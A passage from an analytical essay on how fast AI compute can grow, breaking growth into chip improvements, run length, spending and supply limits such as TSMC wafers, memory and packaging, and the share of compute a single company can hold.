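Some items on the list are more convincing than others. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* calls it "implausible" that number formats can keep shrinking. Epoch AI agrees that developers have captured most of the easy gains and that there is "little or no room to shrink further". Training below 4 bits would probably lose more in quality than it gained in speed. Nvidia's chips have been able to skip zeros since 2020, but most large language models still don't use this feature.

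Joining dies is also a poor source of steady growth. A chip with two dies needs twice the silicon, and Nvidia has reportedly abandoned its plan for a four-die chip.

Moving data more efficiently is the most promising source of further growth. It barely raises peak speed but makes real programs much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 must come from something other than peak speed, such as faster memory or better software. None of the baseline growth rates for chips comes close to 1.8-fold a year. This extra growth can't last indefinitely, because a program can't use more than all of a chip's arithmetic capacity or memory bandwidth, but it shows that peak speed alone can understate progress for several years.

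### AI systems that design chips

AI could also speed up chip design. Dean expects leading AI companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, mostly chips for running finished models. He thinks the effect will be small, because each further improvement in chips is harder to find and companies will use their automated researchers on other problems. He estimates that the average AI chip made in 2027 would do 2.4 times as much computation per unit of area as an H100, instead of 2.2 times without automation, a difference of 9%.

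The second reason looks weaker now than it did in April 2025. If AI labour becomes cheap, a company can design chips and improve algorithms at the same time. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month.

Manufacturing sets a firmer limit. A better design can reach customers within a few years, but TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new process, build the factories and reach high volume. AI systems that began improving transistors today would therefore have little effect on chips sold before the early 2030s. Until then, they could mainly help designers make better use of existing transistors. A twofold improvement over five years would add about 15% a year to growth during that period. That would be another one-time gain, although AI systems might find several in a row.

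### What total compute consists of

Better chips are only one reason why AI companies have more compute. For a single training run,

training compute = spending × peak speed per dollar × running time × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. At $45,000 per 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, $4.5 billion buys a system of 100,000 H100s with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. If it runs for three and a half months (about 9.2 million seconds) at 40% of its peak, it performs about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twenty times as many as Nesov's estimate for GPT-4.

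Epoch AI divided the past growth of the largest training runs into three parts. It counts chips instead of dollars, so its hardware figure measures speed per chip. Each part's share is calculated from the logarithm of its growth factor, because logarithms add up when the factors multiply.

| Source of growth since 2018 | Yearly factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 33% |
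| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |

The factors multiply to growth of about 3.6-fold a year, slightly less than the measured 4.2-fold, because Epoch AI lacks some of the data for many models. Utilisation also seems to have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models have usable figures.

If chips had improved by 10% a year instead of 41%, training compute would still have grown about 3.3-fold a year. Extending the period back to include 2017 raises the growth of chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, probably because the longer period covers the arrival of matrix units.

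Longer training runs contributed more than faster chips did, but they have less room left to grow. Epoch AI finds that running times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, developers generally do better to start later with better chips and methods. If running times stop growing, the 4.2-fold yearly growth in compute falls to about 2.7-fold. Slower progress in chips would partly offset this, because developers would gain less by waiting and could justify somewhat longer runs.

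Leading AI supercomputers have also gained speed from both more chips and faster ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that their speed grew 2.5-fold a year, with each source contributing a factor of 1.6. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and by 2024 xAI's Colossus had 200,000. The record for computing capacity in one datacenter has since grown faster, doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

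Epoch AI estimates that total global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Epoch AI). There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

The 2.5-fold growth is close to the combined growth in spending and performance per dollar. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.53. On a logarithmic scale, spending therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the recent growth, even though performance per dollar was rising unusually fast.

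### Six scenarios

The table shows how fast the amount of compute that companies buy each year would grow under three rates of hardware progress and two rates of spending growth. Fast spending grows 70% a year, as at present, and slow spending grows 3% a year after inflation, about as fast as the world economy.

| Yearly hardware gain per dollar | Spending up 70% a year | Spending up 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
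| 10% | 1.87-fold a year, 23-fold in five years | 1.13-fold a year, 1.9-fold in five years |
| 20% | 2.04-fold a year, 35-fold in five years | 1.24-fold a year, 2.9-fold in five years |
| 40% | 2.38-fold a year, 76-fold in five years | 1.44-fold a year, 6.2-fold in five years |

If hardware gains fell from 40% to 10% a year, compute purchases after five years would be lower by a factor of 3.3 than without the slowdown. If spending growth fell from 70% to 3% a year, they would be lower by a factor of 12. On a logarithmic scale, the end of the spending boom would therefore matter about twice as much as the end of nearly all hardware progress beyond better transistors.

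The end of one-time hardware gains would be less noticeable if it came while spending was still booming, because new compute would continue to double roughly every year. Once spending growth slows, better hardware becomes the main source of growth. Over ten years of slow spending growth, yearly purchases of compute would grow 3.5-fold at the lowest rate of hardware improvement and 39-fold at the highest.

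Spending can't keep growing this fast for long either. Five more years of 70% growth would raise AI investment from $1 trillion a year to $14 trillion. Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is already almost 1% of world output and about 3% of the US economy. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle's capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations. Further growth would then have to come from borrowing, new investors or much higher revenue. If AI sped up the whole economy, spending could keep rising for longer, and 3% a year would be the wrong figure for slow growth.

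Growth in the stock of chips would slow more gradually than growth in purchases, since companies keep using the chips they already have. Suppose purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year and their growth then slows to 1.24-fold. If no chips are retired, the stock still grows by 74% in the first year, 53% in the second and 43% in the third.

The two rates in the table are partly linked. Chip makers pay for research and new factories out of their sales, so if spending stagnated for a long time, hardware progress would probably slow too. A sudden fall in demand could have the opposite effect for a year or two by forcing Nvidia to lower its prices.

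### How much of the world's chip production AI can take

AI chip output has grown so quickly partly because it started as a small share of TSMC's production. A factory that switches from phone chips to AI chips adds to AI compute without new construction. According to Deloitte, worldwide shipments of silicon wafers grew by only about 5.4% in 2025, while chip revenue rose by an expected 22%. Deloitte predicts that AI chips will bring in roughly half of all chip revenue in 2026.

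Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm production in 2023 and that this capacity expands by about 15% a year. Aschenbrenner puts the AI share of advanced wafers, including some 7 nm production, at 5% to 10% in 2024. If spending grows as he forecasts, that share would reach about 25% in 2026 and all of current capacity by 2028. By 2030, AI would need four times as many wafers as TSMC could make in 2024.

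The remaining reserve is easier to judge from wafer counts. Dean expects the industry to make 25 million H100-sized dies in 2027. At Aschenbrenner's 35 usable dies per wafer, that takes about 700,000 wafers. If Aschenbrenner's 2024 figure of 250,000 wafers a month grows by 15% a year, TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm lines could process about 4.6 million wafers in 2027. AI would use about 16% of that capacity, so its share could triple if it can take up to half. With AI silicon growing by 65% a year and total capacity by 15%, the share would reach half in about three years, around 2030.

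Dean expects the limit to take effect sooner, with growth in AI chip production falling from 65% a year to about 25% after 2027. With hardware gains of 20% to 35% a year, new compute would then grow by 50% to 69% a year. The 25% rate limits how many chips money can buy, so it replaces the rate of spending growth in the scenarios rather than multiplying it. If companies try to raise spending by 70% a year when output can grow by only 25%, much of the extra money will go into higher prices.

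Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the dies to their memory, as the main bottlenecks in 2025, rather than wafers. Dean assumes that production lines for both can double each year, but that more complicated packages and taller memory stacks reduce the gain to about 65%.

Lithography machines set a looser limit. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A separate *Compute Forecast*, for 2031, assumes there will be about 700 of them by that year. In theory, the chips they could produce from 2026 onwards would draw another 780 to 870 gigawatts. The *Compute Forecast* projects that AI chips will draw 373 gigawatts by 2031, based on the AI Futures Project's newer forecast of 300 gigawatts by 2030. The machines would allow roughly twice the expected expansion, but shortages of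 memory or packaging could prevent the industry from using them fully.

### How much of the compute one company or one run can use

The largest AI developers' compute can also grow faster than the world total if they take a bigger share of it. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or recommendation systems such as the one that chooses posts on Instagram.

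OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of that stock, and their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, for the two companies to keep growing fourfold a year, world spending on AI hardware would have to more than double every year.

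A single training run uses an even smaller share. The 200,000 chips in Colossus were about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. Aschenbrenner notes that Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s that year, but only about 45,000 of them were in its largest training clusters. In principle, a run could grow more than tenfold just by using more of the existing chips.

But companies have other uses for those chips. Dean expects the leading company to have about 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 and to use only about a fifth of that for training runs, with more going to experiments. The training share would be 4% of the world total, hardly more than Colossus had. The reserve is large, but a company can use it for training only by taking chips away from research or from paying customers.
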